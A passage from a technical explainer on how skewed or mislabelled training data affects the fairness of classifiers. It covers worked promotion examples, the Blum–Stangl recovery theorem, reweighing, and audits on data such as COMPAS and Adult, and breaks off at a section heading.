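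The networks did not create a gap when ε was zero, and they could not widen the gap when ε was ½ because it was already as wide as possible. At values in between, they consistently widened it. The widening peaked at a lower ε for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, than for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. This fits the bell-curve example, because the photographs are harder to classify, and when features are weak, even a mild skew is enough to push most of a group over the cutoff.

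Hall and colleagues conclude that networks widen a gap mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class. Early in training, networks widened the gap heavily when the group was easier to recognise and narrowed it when the class was easier. Both very small networks and the largest ones widened the gap more than medium-sized ones. The very small networks probably did so because they could extract only the easiest features, which included the inversion. The formula does not predict the result for the largest networks, since a larger network should learn the probabilities better. Hall and colleagues suspect that these networks use the group to make their predictions overconfident.

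Poor measurement can have the same effect as weak features. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a finding by Khani and Liang that adding equal noise to every group's features creates a disparity between the groups, and attributes this partly to the group being easier to learn than the target. If a firm's past promotion rates differ for men and women, adding performance ratings that are equally unreliable for both may therefore still treat them unequally.

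The worked example also assumes that scores vary equally in both groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a classifier can amplify bias because features and labels vary by different amounts in each group. But its results require roughly bell-shaped data and do not cover records with missing features.

### When the classifier cannot see the group

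A classifier without access to gender or any proxy for it must use one cutoff for everyone. The overall promotion rate in the men-favoured sample is 50%, so that cutoff stays at a true probability of one half. With the 65% score, the classifier favours 54.5% of men and 45.5% of women in the skewed sample, a women-to-men ratio of 0.83. On an unskewed test set, the ratio is 1. There is still a gap in the skewed sample only because a larger share of its men than its women have high scores.

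The best fair network for that sample had almost the same figures, with a ratio of 0.83 and an accuracy of 64.8%. Its decisions for men and women were much like those of a classifier without access to gender.

Stronger features lower the ratio if the classifier cannot see gender. In the skewed sample, the ratio falls to 0.65 with the 85% score and to 0.54, the label ratio, with a perfect score. If the classifier can see gender, stronger features instead raise the ratio toward the label ratio. In this example, a classifier therefore needs some information about gender to produce a wider gap than the one in the labels.

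That information need not be accurate. Suppose gender is missing, but a proxy, such as the employee's department, matches it for 80% of men and 80% of women and carries no other information about promotion. Among people whose proxy indicates "man", the sample promotion rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35%, or 59%, so their cutoff is 0.41. The cutoff for people whose proxy indicates "woman" is 0.59. With the 65% score, the classifier's ratio in the skewed sample is 0.56, much closer to the label ratio than to the 0.83 of a classifier without the proxy.

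### What group share changes

For a classifier that uses gender as an input, the formula does not depend on group share. The factor a compares a group's true odds with its own sample odds, so the number of men does not affect the women's cutoff. This is consistent with the small change in the promotion experiment when the number of men doubled, although that was not the only difference.

If a classifier uses neither gender nor a proxy for it, group share affects the classifier only by changing the overall promotion rate. If men outnumber women two to one and the rates stay at 65% and 35%, the overall rate is 55% and everyone's cutoff falls to 0.45. With the 65% score, the ratio in the skewed sample rises slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86. On an unskewed test set, the ratio remains 1 at any group share because men and women have the same scores and the same cutoff.

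Proxies make group share matter more, and having fewer women in the sample can sometimes help women. If the sample is 90% men and the proxy is again right for 80% of each group, most of the people whose proxy points to "woman" are men. This raises the sample promotion rate among people with that proxy value to about 56%, so their cutoff is 0.44 instead of the 0.59 it would be with equal numbers of men and women.

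This assumes that the classifier has learned the probabilities exactly, which is least likely for a very small group. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a minority contributes little to the total training error, the fully trained model is very close to one trained on the majority alone. Gradient descent tends to get close to the majority's model first and then move slowly, because the remaining corrections are small.

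Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay on an image task in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. A network first trained only on the majority needed an average of 469 more passes through the full data to incorporate the minority's characteristics, although its weights changed by only 0.6%. They describe ordinary training as lasting a few hundred passes, so a developer could easily stop too soon. A group's share of the data can therefore affect a classifier through incomplete learning, even when the groups' positive rates are equal.

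### Tracing a known skew into the predictions

By 2023, fairness researchers could predict a model's bias from the make-up of its training data for at least one kind of skew. *Position* (2026) argues that they can measure this bias after training but cannot predict it, which is a fair description of much of the field. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023) multiplied the odds of a label by a known factor Δ in one subgroup of the training data, then asked whether the skew reached the model's predictions and whether an auditor could find it there. Their Δ is 1/a in the formula above, so moving men from 50% to 65% corresponds to a Δ of 1.86.

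The main experiment uses records of 7,214 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Journalists at ProPublica compiled these records to investigate COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The classifiers predict whether police will rearrest a defendant within two years. In this experiment, the skew makes the unfavourable label, rearrest, more common in a subgroup, so the subgroup looks more dangerous than it is.

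1. Split the records at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. In the training data, redraw the chosen subgroup with replacement, giving rearrested people Δ times the weight of the others.
3. Train a classifier on gender, race, severity of the charge, whether the defendant is under 25, and number of earlier offences.
4. Compute each test defendant's predicted probability of rearrest, leaving the test set unskewed.
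5. Run Bias Scan, an auditing program that searches all combinations of feature values for the subgroup whose risk the classifier overestimates most clearly.

Ravishankar and colleagues used two subgroups, all women and white women, and two types of classifier, a random forest and logistic regression. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature. They raised Δ from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25 and ran 100 trials for every combination. At a Δ of 10, a true risk of 50% becomes a predicted risk of 91%.

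#### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem gives the score that Bias Scan should assign to the skewed subgroup, if the classifier has enough data and can represent the skewed probabilities. In a large test set, each member of the subgroup adds an average of

ln(Δp + 1 − p) − p ln Δ,

where p is the person's true probability of having the label. This quantity is zero when Δ is 1 and rises with Δ.

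The second theorem gives a threshold for the highest score, chosen so that the probability of exceeding it by chance is at most a given false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.202M + 0.86√M, where M is the number of different feature combinations in the test set. The threshold does not depend on the number of people, but the score of a skewed subgroup keeps growing as more people enter the test set. This implies the third theorem, that with enough data the auditor will almost certainly detect any Δ above 1. The fourth theorem gives the smallest Δ that the auditor can detect in a test set of fixed size.

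Detecting a skew can take a lot of data. With 100 feature combinations, the threshold is about 29. If everyone in the subgroup has a true probability of 50%, doubling the odds (Δ = 2) adds 0.059 per person to the expected score, which passes the threshold at about 490 people. With Δ = 1.25, it takes about 4,600. An auditor with a few hundred records could easily miss a skew that affects every decision about a group.

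#### What happened in the court records

When the skew covered all women, logistic regression matched the theory almost perfectly. Above the detectable Δ, Bias Scan found nearly the same subgroup that the experimenters had skewed. The random forest gave similar results, but at large Δ its scores were slightly above the theoretical values, probably because some feature combinations had few or no examples left without a rearrest.

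When the skew was in white women's records, the random forest learned it, and the subgroup that Bias Scan found had an overlap of about 0.9 with the true one, where 1 means identical. With logistic regression, the overlap never rose much above 0.4, even at high Δ. That model had no term for the combination of being white and being a woman, so it learned a smaller overestimate for all women and another for all white people. This spread the skew to white men and to women of other races, whose records were unaltered. Adding a term for white women restored the match with the theory.

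The skew in the crossed promotion sample exists only in combinations of gender and age, so logistic regression without terms for those combinations would largely miss it. A simple model can therefore hide a skew from an auditor, or shift it onto other people, without removing its cause.

#### What happened in the police records

The second experiment used 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Ravishankar and colleagues used each stop's location and circumstances to estimate the chance that police would find a weapon. If police had made only the stops with a chance of at least 10%, they would have made 4.8% of the stops and found 46% of the weapons. The share of stopped people who were neither Black nor Hispanic would have risen from 9% to 23%.

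These more likely stops served as a less biased test set. The training data also included between 0% and 100% of the less likely stops, and a random forest predicted from borough, sex and age whether the stopped person was Black. Bias Scan identified a subgroup, people under 70 stopped outside the Bronx, in which the less likely stops raised the odds of that label by a factor of up to 2.675. Bias Scan found the same subgroup whenever the training data included any of the less likely stops, with scores about 16% below the theoretical values.

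This evidence is weaker than the court experiment's. Nobody knew the true subgroup or its Δ, so Ravishankar and colleagues took the subgroup from Bias Scan's own result on the most skewed data and estimated a single Δ for it. The police stops in the test data also reflect where officers chose to patrol, so they are not an unbiased standard.

The theorems concern predicted probabilities, whose odds shift by exactly the factor the experimenter applied. The cutoff then widens the gap in yes-or-no decisions further. Neither experiment measures that gap, and an audit of probabilities alone would not show how much the cutoff adds to it.

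### When the population changes after training

A skew can also arise after a classifier is trained, when a group's positive rate changes in the population it judges. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study this case in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They use the same condition as the odds formula, that only the positive rates change and the features of people with a given label and group stay the same. As in the earlier comparison of skewed and unskewed test sets, a fixed classifier keeps its true and false positive rates, but its predicted positive rates change.

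Equalized odds therefore gives the same result before and after the change, but demographic parity usually does not. In the worked example with the 65% score, the true positive rates differ by 54 percentage points on both the skewed and the unskewed test set, while the ratio of predicted positive rates moves from 0.24 to 0.29. However, retraining the classifier on the new data changes its cutoffs, which changes its true and false positive rates.

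Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier that satisfies demographic parity at one pair of group positive rates generally cannot satisfy it at another, unless the changes in the two groups balance. This can happen, for example, when both groups' rates rise equally and the classifier separates the two labels equally well in each group. In tests on resampled Adult data, the difference in predicted positive rates was 15 points when the groups' positive rates were 20% and 25%, and 22 points when they were 8% and 45%.

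The proposed remedy estimates each group's new positive rate from unlabelled records, uses the odds formula to correct the probabilities, and then chooses a separate cutoff for each group. When the groups' positive rates were 15% and 40%, it reduced the difference in predicted positive rates from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In simulated data, most of the improvement came from the separate cutoffs, which reduced the difference from 10.6 points to 2.3 without the odds correction and to 2.0 with it. Equalising the predicted positive rates also raised the gap in equalized odds from about 3 points to 15, because the separate cutoffs made the groups' true positive rates diverge.

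## When a fairness constraint can undo the skew: the Blum–Stangl model and its tests

Correcting a skew with the odds formula requires an estimate of each group's original positive rate, which a firm with only skewed records cannot get directly. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a learner could do without that estimate. They train on the skewed data but accept only classifiers that satisfy a fairness constraint, which is a requirement to treat the groups equally in some respect, such as having equal true positive rates. Constraints usually reduce accuracy because they rule out some classifiers, but when the data are misleading, the excluded classifiers may be ones that only look accurate.

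### The model

The population consists of an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of it. Each group's best classifier is the most accurate one that its recorded features allow, and the two classifiers may follow different rules. If one rule suited both groups, a learner could take it from group A's undistorted data. Strong candidates are the people whom their group's best classifier favours, and everyone else is a weak candidate.

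Blum and Stangl assume that, before any distortion, the same share p of each group are strong candidates. They also assume that each person's true label contradicts the best classifier's prediction with the same probability η, the noise rate, which is below one half. A strong candidate therefore has a positive true label with probability 1 − η and a weak one with probability η, so both groups have a positive rate of p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. The features don't reveal everything that decided a promotion, so a strong candidate whom the firm did not promote is still correctly labelled.

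Three distortions then affect group B alone:

1. Each person with the positive label stays in the data with probability β_POS.
2. Each person with the negative label stays with probability β_NEG.
3. Each positive label still in the data flips to negative with probability ν.

The first two are selection bias that depends on the label, and the third is label bias. The learner has unlimited data and may use group membership. It succeeds if it learns the best possible classifier for both groups. Blum and Stangl call this recovery.

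### How a learner comes to reject a whole group

In an example with 900 men and 900 women, half of each group are strong candidates and the noise rate is 1/3. The training data includes only a third of the promoted women, but everyone else.

| Women | Promoted, before removal | Promoted, after removal | Not promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Weak candidates | 150 | 50 | 300 |
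| All | 450 | 150 | 450 |

Unpromoted women now outnumber promoted ones even among the strong candidates. A learner that only minimizes errors will reject all 600 women, because doing so makes 150 errors, while the best possible classifier makes 200. On the original 900 women, the best classifier makes fewer errors than rejecting everyone, 300 compared with 450.

The removal causes the same cutoff shift as before. It raises the women's cutoff on the true probability from 1/2 to 3/4, so the learner rejects even strong women, whose true probability is only 2/3. The change is abrupt because the true probability takes only two values here. The learner still finds the best classifier if 51% of promoted women remain in the training data, but it rejects every woman if 49% do.

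In general, if all the unpromoted women remain, removal causes the collapse when β_POS falls below η/(1 − η). Without noise, the collapse never happens, because every strong candidate has the positive label and some of them always remain. Flipping labels causes the collapse sooner, because each flip among strong candidates both subtracts a promoted woman and adds an unpromoted one. At a noise rate of 1/3, flipping just over a quarter of the women's positive labels is enough.

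### The recovery theorem

Suppose the learner must also satisfy equal opportunity on the skewed data. If it rejects every woman, the women's true positive rate is zero, so it has to reject every promoted man too. Rejecting all the men does this with the fewest errors, 450, which brings the total to 600. The best possible classifier makes 300 errors on the men and 200 on the women, so it now has the lower total, 500.

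Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality rules out rejecting everyone, and it concerns only strong candidates. In group A, a share 1 − η of strong candidates are promoted and a share η are not, a difference of 1 − 2η. In group B, a share (1 − η)β_POS of strong candidates were promoted and remain in the data. A share ν of these now carry a negative label. Each flip removes a positive label and adds a negative one, which gives the factor 1 − 2ν. The unpromoted strong candidates who remain, a share ηβ_NEG, are subtracted. The expression weights the two groups by their original shares. It is positive if, across both groups, strong candidates with a positive label still outnumber those with a negative one.

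The second inequality does the same for weak candidates and rules out favouring everyone. Neither inequality contains p, because each compares labels within one kind of candidate.

#### Why only three classifiers matter

The proof first shows that the best possible classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the skewed data. Removal and flipping affect promoted women at random, whether they are strong or weak candidates, so the share of promoted women who are strong stays the same. In the example, this share is 2/3 both before (300/450) and after (100/150), the same as for men.

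Any other classifier can differ from the best one by rejecting some strong candidates, accepting some weak ones, or both. If it does both, Blum and Stangl undo a little of each in proportions that keep the true positive rate fixed, which always reduces the number of errors. They repeat this until only one kind of departure is left. Equal opportunity then requires that departure to be equally large in both groups. The number of errors changes linearly with the size of the departure, so the minimum must be at the best classifier, at rejecting everyone, or at accepting everyone. The two inequalities rule out the last two.

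#### A group share of one third

With r = 1/3 and the distortion from the example, the first expression is (2/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(2/9 − 1/3) = 5/27 and the second is 11/27. Both are positive, so the learner recovers.

The first inequality is hardest to satisfy when all of group B's records are present and nearly all of its positive labels have been flipped. The bracket then approaches −1, and the condition becomes (2/3)(1 − 2η) > 1/3, or η < 1/4. Below that noise rate, equal opportunity recovers from any mixture of removal and flipping that leaves some correct positive labels. If promoted people have been removed but no labels flipped, the limit is higher, at η < 0.4. At a noise rate of 0.45, recovery requires more than 45% of the promoted people in group B to remain.

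A smaller disadvantaged group is easier to protect, because rejecting everyone then causes more errors in group A. In the collapse case, recovery works as long as women make up less than three quarters of the original population. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover a large group whose data are mostly distorted.

### Why equalized odds and demographic parity fail

Equalized odds undoes the effect of removal under the same conditions as equal opportunity, because removing examples at random within a cell doesn't change the false positive rate either. But it fails when labels are flipped. Suppose the data again contain 900 men and 900 women, this time without noise, and a third of the women's 450 positive labels are flipped. The best classifier favours all the strong candidates, so its true positive rate is 100% for both groups. Its false positive rate is zero for men but 25% for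 women (150/600), because the 150 women with flipped labels count as false positives. Equalized odds therefore rules out this classifier, even though it is right about everyone.

Demographic parity fails under removal even without noise. If half of the promoted women are removed from the data, 225 strong and 450 weak women remain. The best classifier favours a third of these women and half of the men, so the constraint excludes it. To comply, a learner must favour weak women or reject strong men. An unconstrained learner would have made no errors on these data, so the constraint causes errors instead of correcting them. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) likewise show in *How to Be Fair?* that minimising a fairness measure does not always lead to the fairest possible distribution.

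Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity has similar problems with flipped labels does not follow from their model, because flipping labels doesn't add or remove anyone from the sample. In the example with 150 flipped labels, the best classifier still favours half of the men and half of the women, and it makes the fewest errors of any classifier that meets the constraint.

Sharma and Deshpande later derived exact conditions for demographic parity. Without noise, these conditions hold whenever group B is less than half of the population. This result is compatible with the removal example, which it seems to contradict, if the two measure parity on different people. Sharma and Deshpande appear to measure it on the original population, where the best classifier selects both groups at the same rate. A firm that has lost many promotion outcomes but still has everyone's features could also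 measure parity on its original population.

### Other kinds of noise and other classifiers

The same paper by Sharma and Deshpande reaches the recovery theorem by a shorter route. With c = β_NEG/β_POS, they show that the three distortions turn group B's true probability q(x) into

(1 − ν)q(x) / ((1 − c)q(x) + c),

which is the earlier formula for q′(x) with a factor for flipped labels. The order of people within the group again stays the same, so the most accurate classifier under equal opportunity still amounts to one cutoff on the true probability for each group. Since everyone's true probability is either η or 1 − η, any cutoff between those values separates strong candidates from weak ones perfectly. The constraint does not have to restore the cutoff of one half. It only has to bring it back into that interval.

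This argument shows that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. Blum and Stangl had already noted that if either fails, the learner does at least as well by rejecting or favouring everyone. The new proof also covers noise that varies from person to person, if it never exceeds a maximum below one half and the groups' positive rates stay equal. The inequalities are the same, with this maximum in place of η.

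Real data rarely leave such a clear interval, since many people have a true probability near one half. Sharma and Deshpande therefore allow the classifier to abstain, at a fixed penalty δ. The best such classifier abstains whenever the true probability is between δ and 1 − δ. If this classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the remaining people, the constrained learner recovers its decisions about them under the same two inequalities. With weak features, this guarantee may exclude many people. In the bell-curve example with the 65% score, a penalty of 0.35 would exclude 54% of the population.

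Blum and Stangl's most general result covers any data and any family of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions. It assumes that the family's most accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity and would remain the most accurate after any small change, of size ε, to the probabilities. It also requires β_POS to be within a factor of 1 ± ε of β_NEG. With an ε of 0.05, if the data lose 90% of the unpromoted women, they must also lose between 89.5% and 90.5% of the promoted women. This is close to random removal, so the result does not cover the collapse case.

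### Finite data and unequal groups

The theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much data a learner needs. They simulated people with three features and gave each group its own rule for who is a strong candidate, so that about half of each group was strong. Group B was 20% of the population, and the noise rate was 0.4. They removed varying shares of group B's positives from the training data, trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under an equalized odds constraint, and repeated the experiment 50 times. They measured the share of unskewed test cases on which the trained model agreed with the best possible classifier.

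| Training records | Average agreement with the constraint |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 records and 90% of group B's positives missing, agreement within group B was only about 64%. Even with 3,000 records, the unconstrained model did better whenever 20% or less of those positives were missing. So for a small data set with a mild skew, the constraint can do more harm than the skew. Akpinar and colleagues omit a term from the recovery condition in their paper, but their settings also satisfy the correct version.

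They then dropped the assumption that the groups have equal shares of strong candidates. They kept group B's share at 50%, varied group A's, removed 40% of group B's positives and trained on 30,000 records. When 80% of group A were strong candidates, agreement within group B fell to 42.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The reason is that the best classifier no longer has equal true positive rates. Its rate in a group is

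(1 − η)p / ((1 − η)p + η(1 − p)).

With a noise rate of 0.4, the best classifier's true positive rate is 60% in a group where half are strong candidates and 86% in a group where four fifths are. The equal opportunity constraint therefore excludes this classifier even if nobody has skewed the data. A noise rate of 0.4 is severe, since even the best classifier is then wrong about 40% of people. At 0.1, the two rates would be 90% and 97%, and without noise both would be 100%. Differences in the share of strong candidates therefore matter most for equal opportunity when the features are weak.

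Blum and Stangl concede that the assumption of equal rates may be unrealistic, but point to settings where it is plausible, such as offences that groups commit about equally often but are arrested for at very different rates. In the Adult data, where men have the positive label far more often than women, the assumption could hold only if the records were heavily distorted, and no one can tell from the records alone whether they were.

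Akpinar and colleagues also found that the constrained model did worse as the noise in group B's labels differed more from the noise in group A's. This confirms the weakness of equalized odds under label bias, but it is not evidence against equal opportunity, which they did not test there. Removing 99% of group B at random, regardless of label, also lowered agreement within the group to 69.4%. No constraint can supply the missing information about how group B's features relate to its labels.

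### Reweighing

A learner can also give some records more weight instead of using the constraint. In the collapse case, each remaining promoted woman would count three times, so that the women's weighted positive rate matches the men's 50%. Blum and Stangl prove that weighting group B's positives in this way recovers the best classifier when positives have been removed or when labels have been flipped, but not always when both have happened.

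Their counterexample has no noise, and a quarter of each group are strong candidates. Of 1,200 women, 300 are promoted and 900 are not. If two thirds of the unpromoted women are removed and half of the women's positive labels are flipped, 600 women remain, 150 of them with a positive label. Their positive rate is still 25%, the same as the men's, so the method finds nothing to correct. But the 300 strong women now have 150 positive and 150 negative labels, so the learner does equally well by rejecting every woman. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier here.

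The standard version, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012 under the name reweighing, adjusts all four combinations of group and label. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the formula. A person in group s with label y receives the weight

W = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y),

where P(s) is the group's share of the sample, P(y) the label's share and P(s, y) the share of people with both. If group and label were independent, P(s, y) would equal P(s) × P(y), so the weight is the size that a cell should have divided by the size it has.

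The skewed sample from the collapse case has 900 men and 600 women. Of these 1,500 people, 600 (40%) have the positive label. At that rate, the sample should contain 240 promoted women. It contains 150, so each gets a weight of 1.6.

| Cell | People | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted men | 450 | 360 | 0.8 |
| Unpromoted men | 450 | 540 | 1.2 |
| Promoted women | 150 | 240 | 1.6 |
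| Unpromoted women | 450 | 360 | 0.8 |

Among strong female candidates, the 100 who were promoted now count as 160 and the 150 who were not count as 120, so the classifier again predicts promotion for this group. It still predicts no promotion for weak female candidates, whose weighted counts are 80 promoted and 240 unpromoted. The men's results don't change, so reweighing recovers the best classifier here.

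Reweighing does this without restoring the original positive rates. Both groups now have a weighted positive rate of 40% instead of 50%, so both cutoffs are at a true probability of 0.6. If the noise rate were above 0.4, strong candidates would fall below that cutoff, and the learner would reject both men and women. When half of each group are strong candidates and only positives have been removed, reweighing succeeds under the same condition as the equal opportunity constraint.

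The weights correct for differences in positive rates, not in group size. If the data contains few women but they have the same positive rate as men, every weight is 1 and reweighing changes nothing.

### An audit with 110 skewed training sets

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Testing and Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias*, used the Blum–Stangl distortions to test fairness methods from software toolkits. They varied β_POS and β_NEG from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 100 combinations. Separately, they flipped between 0% and 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in ten steps. They trained every method on all 110 versions of each data set, repeated this five times, and always tested on unskewed data.

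Sharma and colleagues used five datasets: Adult (about 45,000 people, grouped by sex), records of a bank's marketing campaign (41,000, by age), COMPAS court records (6,000, by race), German credit records (1,000, by sex) and 20,000 artificial training cases. They measured the error rate and the gaps in equal opportunity and demographic parity. They call a method stable if its results change little as the skew increases.

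| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the four cells once, before training | Stable |
| Adaptive reweighing | Retrains repeatedly and adjusts the weights each time | Stable |
| Exponentiated gradient | Trains a series of weighted classifiers and picks among them at random for each decision | Stable |
| Grid search | Same approach, but settles on one classifier | Very unstable |
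| Equalized odds post-processing | Alters the predictions of a finished classifier | Stable in fairness, but not in error rate |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that depend on the group | Good on artificial data, unstable on Adult |
| GerryFair | Seeks fairness across many overlapping subgroups | So unstable on Adult that its results left the chart |

Before any skew was added, most of the methods had a smaller gap than plain logistic regression but were somewhat less accurate. As the skew grew, many became both less accurate and less fair than logistic regression trained on the original data. A firm that can collect better records may therefore benefit more from doing so than from using any of these corrections.

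The three stable methods also did well on average, which matters because a method can be consistently mediocre. Exponentiated gradient and adaptive reweighing were often among the three methods with the smallest average gaps, and both kinds of reweighing were often among the three with the lowest average error. Sharma and colleagues also cite a separate benchmark by Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson in which reweighing and exponentiated gradient stayed stable when the group attribute contained errors.

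The audit's design probably makes reweighing look more effective than it is, for two reasons. The audit never applied removal and flipping together, which is the case where Blum and Stangl's weights fail. Also, some of the 100 combinations make the data more even. In Adult, keeping all the women with the positive label and three tenths of the other women raises the women's positive rate from 11% to about 30%, almost the same as the men's 31%.

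#### What the stability theorem guarantees

Sharma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why reweighing held up. Let L be the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, and L′ the loss after reweighing. Suppose the data keep a share β of one label in the disadvantaged group. For any classifier f, they prove that

(α²/4) × E[L(f)] ≤ E_β[L′(f)] ≤ (4/α) × E[L(f)],

where E is the average over the original population, E_β the average over the skewed one, and α the size of the smallest of the four original cells divided by the largest.

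Neither limit contains β. Random removal within a cell changes the cell's weight but not its average loss. After reweighing, that weight is proportional to P(s) × P(y) in the skewed sample. This product stays well above zero even if almost all the promoted women are removed, because other women and other promoted people remain. In the collapse example, the women's cutoff approaches 1 as more promoted women are removed, but reweighing keeps it at or below 2/3 no matter how many are removed.

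But the guarantee is loose. With four equal cells, the reweighed loss can be anywhere from a quarter of the original loss to four times the original. In Adult, where α is about 0.08, it can be anywhere from roughly 0.0015 to 50 times the original.

A second theorem bounds the loss of the classifier that a learner obtains from N records. That classifier's loss on unskewed data is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible loss, plus a sampling term that shrinks as N grows. If the loss is the error rate, the bound is informative only when the best classifier is wrong about fewer than one person in 16, even with equal cells. Reducing the sampling term to five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 19 million records when a tenth of the promoted women remain. The theorems, which do not cover flipped labels, explain why reweighing need not break down as removal becomes extreme, but the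 evidence that it works well on data sets of ordinary size comes from the experiments.

### Later tests

More recent studies have used different settings rather than repeating the audit. In *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) added controlled bias to real data with little initial discrimination. They tested reweighing, "massaging" (relabelling selected people before training) and leaving out the group attribute, and found that the methods' effectiveness also depends on characteristics of the data set. In 2026, Legast and colleagues compared eight correction methods and found that performance depends on the type of bias.

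Reweighing can also be stable because it changes very little. In one simulation with injected bias, *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) reports an approval rate for the disadvantaged group of 14.7% without correction, 17.1% with automatic reweighting and 53.0% with a demographic parity constraint. In another, the corresponding rates were 5.5%, 9.3% and 65.8%. Judging which rate is closest to correct requires knowing how many people in the group deserved approval before the bias was added, which a fairness measure computed on the skewed data cannot show.

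## Missing people or wrong labels: which does more harm

A firm that wants fairer training data could collect more records of women or check the labels on the records it already has. Ceccon and colleagues compared the two problems by randomly removing members of a disadvantaged group from some training sets and flipping some of the group's positive labels to negative in others. The false labels usually did far more damage. A well-known earlier study of chest X-rays had found that having too few women or men in the training data makes diagnosis worse for the underrepresented sex. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in what they removed, how they measured harm and how much data remained.

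### Removing people and flipping labels in eight tasks

The comparison uses seven data sets. Adult appears twice, once split by gender and once by marital status, which makes eight tasks.

| Data | Positive label | Advantaged and disadvantaged group | Positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men, women | 31%, 11% |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Married, unmarried | 45%, 7% |
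| COMPAS | No new offence within two years | White, Black | 61%, 48% |
| Crime | Low rate of violent crime in a community | White, other | 73%, 18% |
| Folktables (US census survey) | In employment | White, other | 57%, 50% |
| German credit | Good credit risk | Over 25, 25 or younger | 73%, 58% |
| NIH chest X-rays | Disease present | Men, women | 41%, 40% |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin photographs | Tumour present | Lighter skin, darkest skin | 28%, 19% |

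In the two medical tasks, disease counts as the favourable label because a patient whose disease the program detects can get treatment.

Ceccon and colleagues ran each experiment as follows.

1. Split the data at random, usually into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.
2. In the training and tuning data, remove 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group at random, or flip the same share of its positive labels.
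3. Train classifiers that do not receive the group attribute. For the tables these were logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector classifier, and for the images deep neural networks.
4. Measure the results on the unskewed test set.
5. Repeat ten times and average.

The next table gives the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The figures for the tabular data come from logistic regression. The last column gives proxy strength, which is important for the discussion below.

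| Task | Unaltered | 80% removed | All removed | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
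| Folktables | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In Adult, removing 80% of the women left the gap at about 0.09, while flipping 80% of their positive labels raised it from 0.08 to 0.52. In the chest X-rays, removing every woman raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, and flipping every positive label raised it to 0.48. Removal widened the gap by a statistically significant amount only in these two tasks.

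Flipping labels also affected far fewer records than removing people. Adult's training data contain about 12,500 women, about 1,400 of them with the positive label. Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels changes about 280 records, yet it gave logistic regression the same gap, 0.21, as removing all 12,500 women. The random forest had a larger gap after all the women were removed (0.30) than after a fifth of their positive labels were flipped (0.20).

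#### Why flipping moves the cutoff and random removal does not

The odds formula explains most of this contrast. If a classifier can tell which people are women, removing women at random leaves their cutoff at a true probability of 0.5. Flipping a share f of women's positive labels to negative multiplies each woman's probability of a positive label by 1 − f, which raises the cutoff to 0.5/(1 − f). With 20% flipped, the cutoff is 0.63. With more than 50% flipped, even a woman whose true label is certain to be positive is more likely to be labelled negative, so the classifier that best fits the flipped labels rejects every woman. In Adult, women's true positive rate fell from 53% to 40% when 20% of these labels were flipped, and to 7% when 80% were.

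The experiment therefore provides little evidence about removal that depends on the label. If 80% of the women with the positive label had been removed and all the others kept, the women's cutoff would have risen to 0.83.

#### Why total removal sometimes helps

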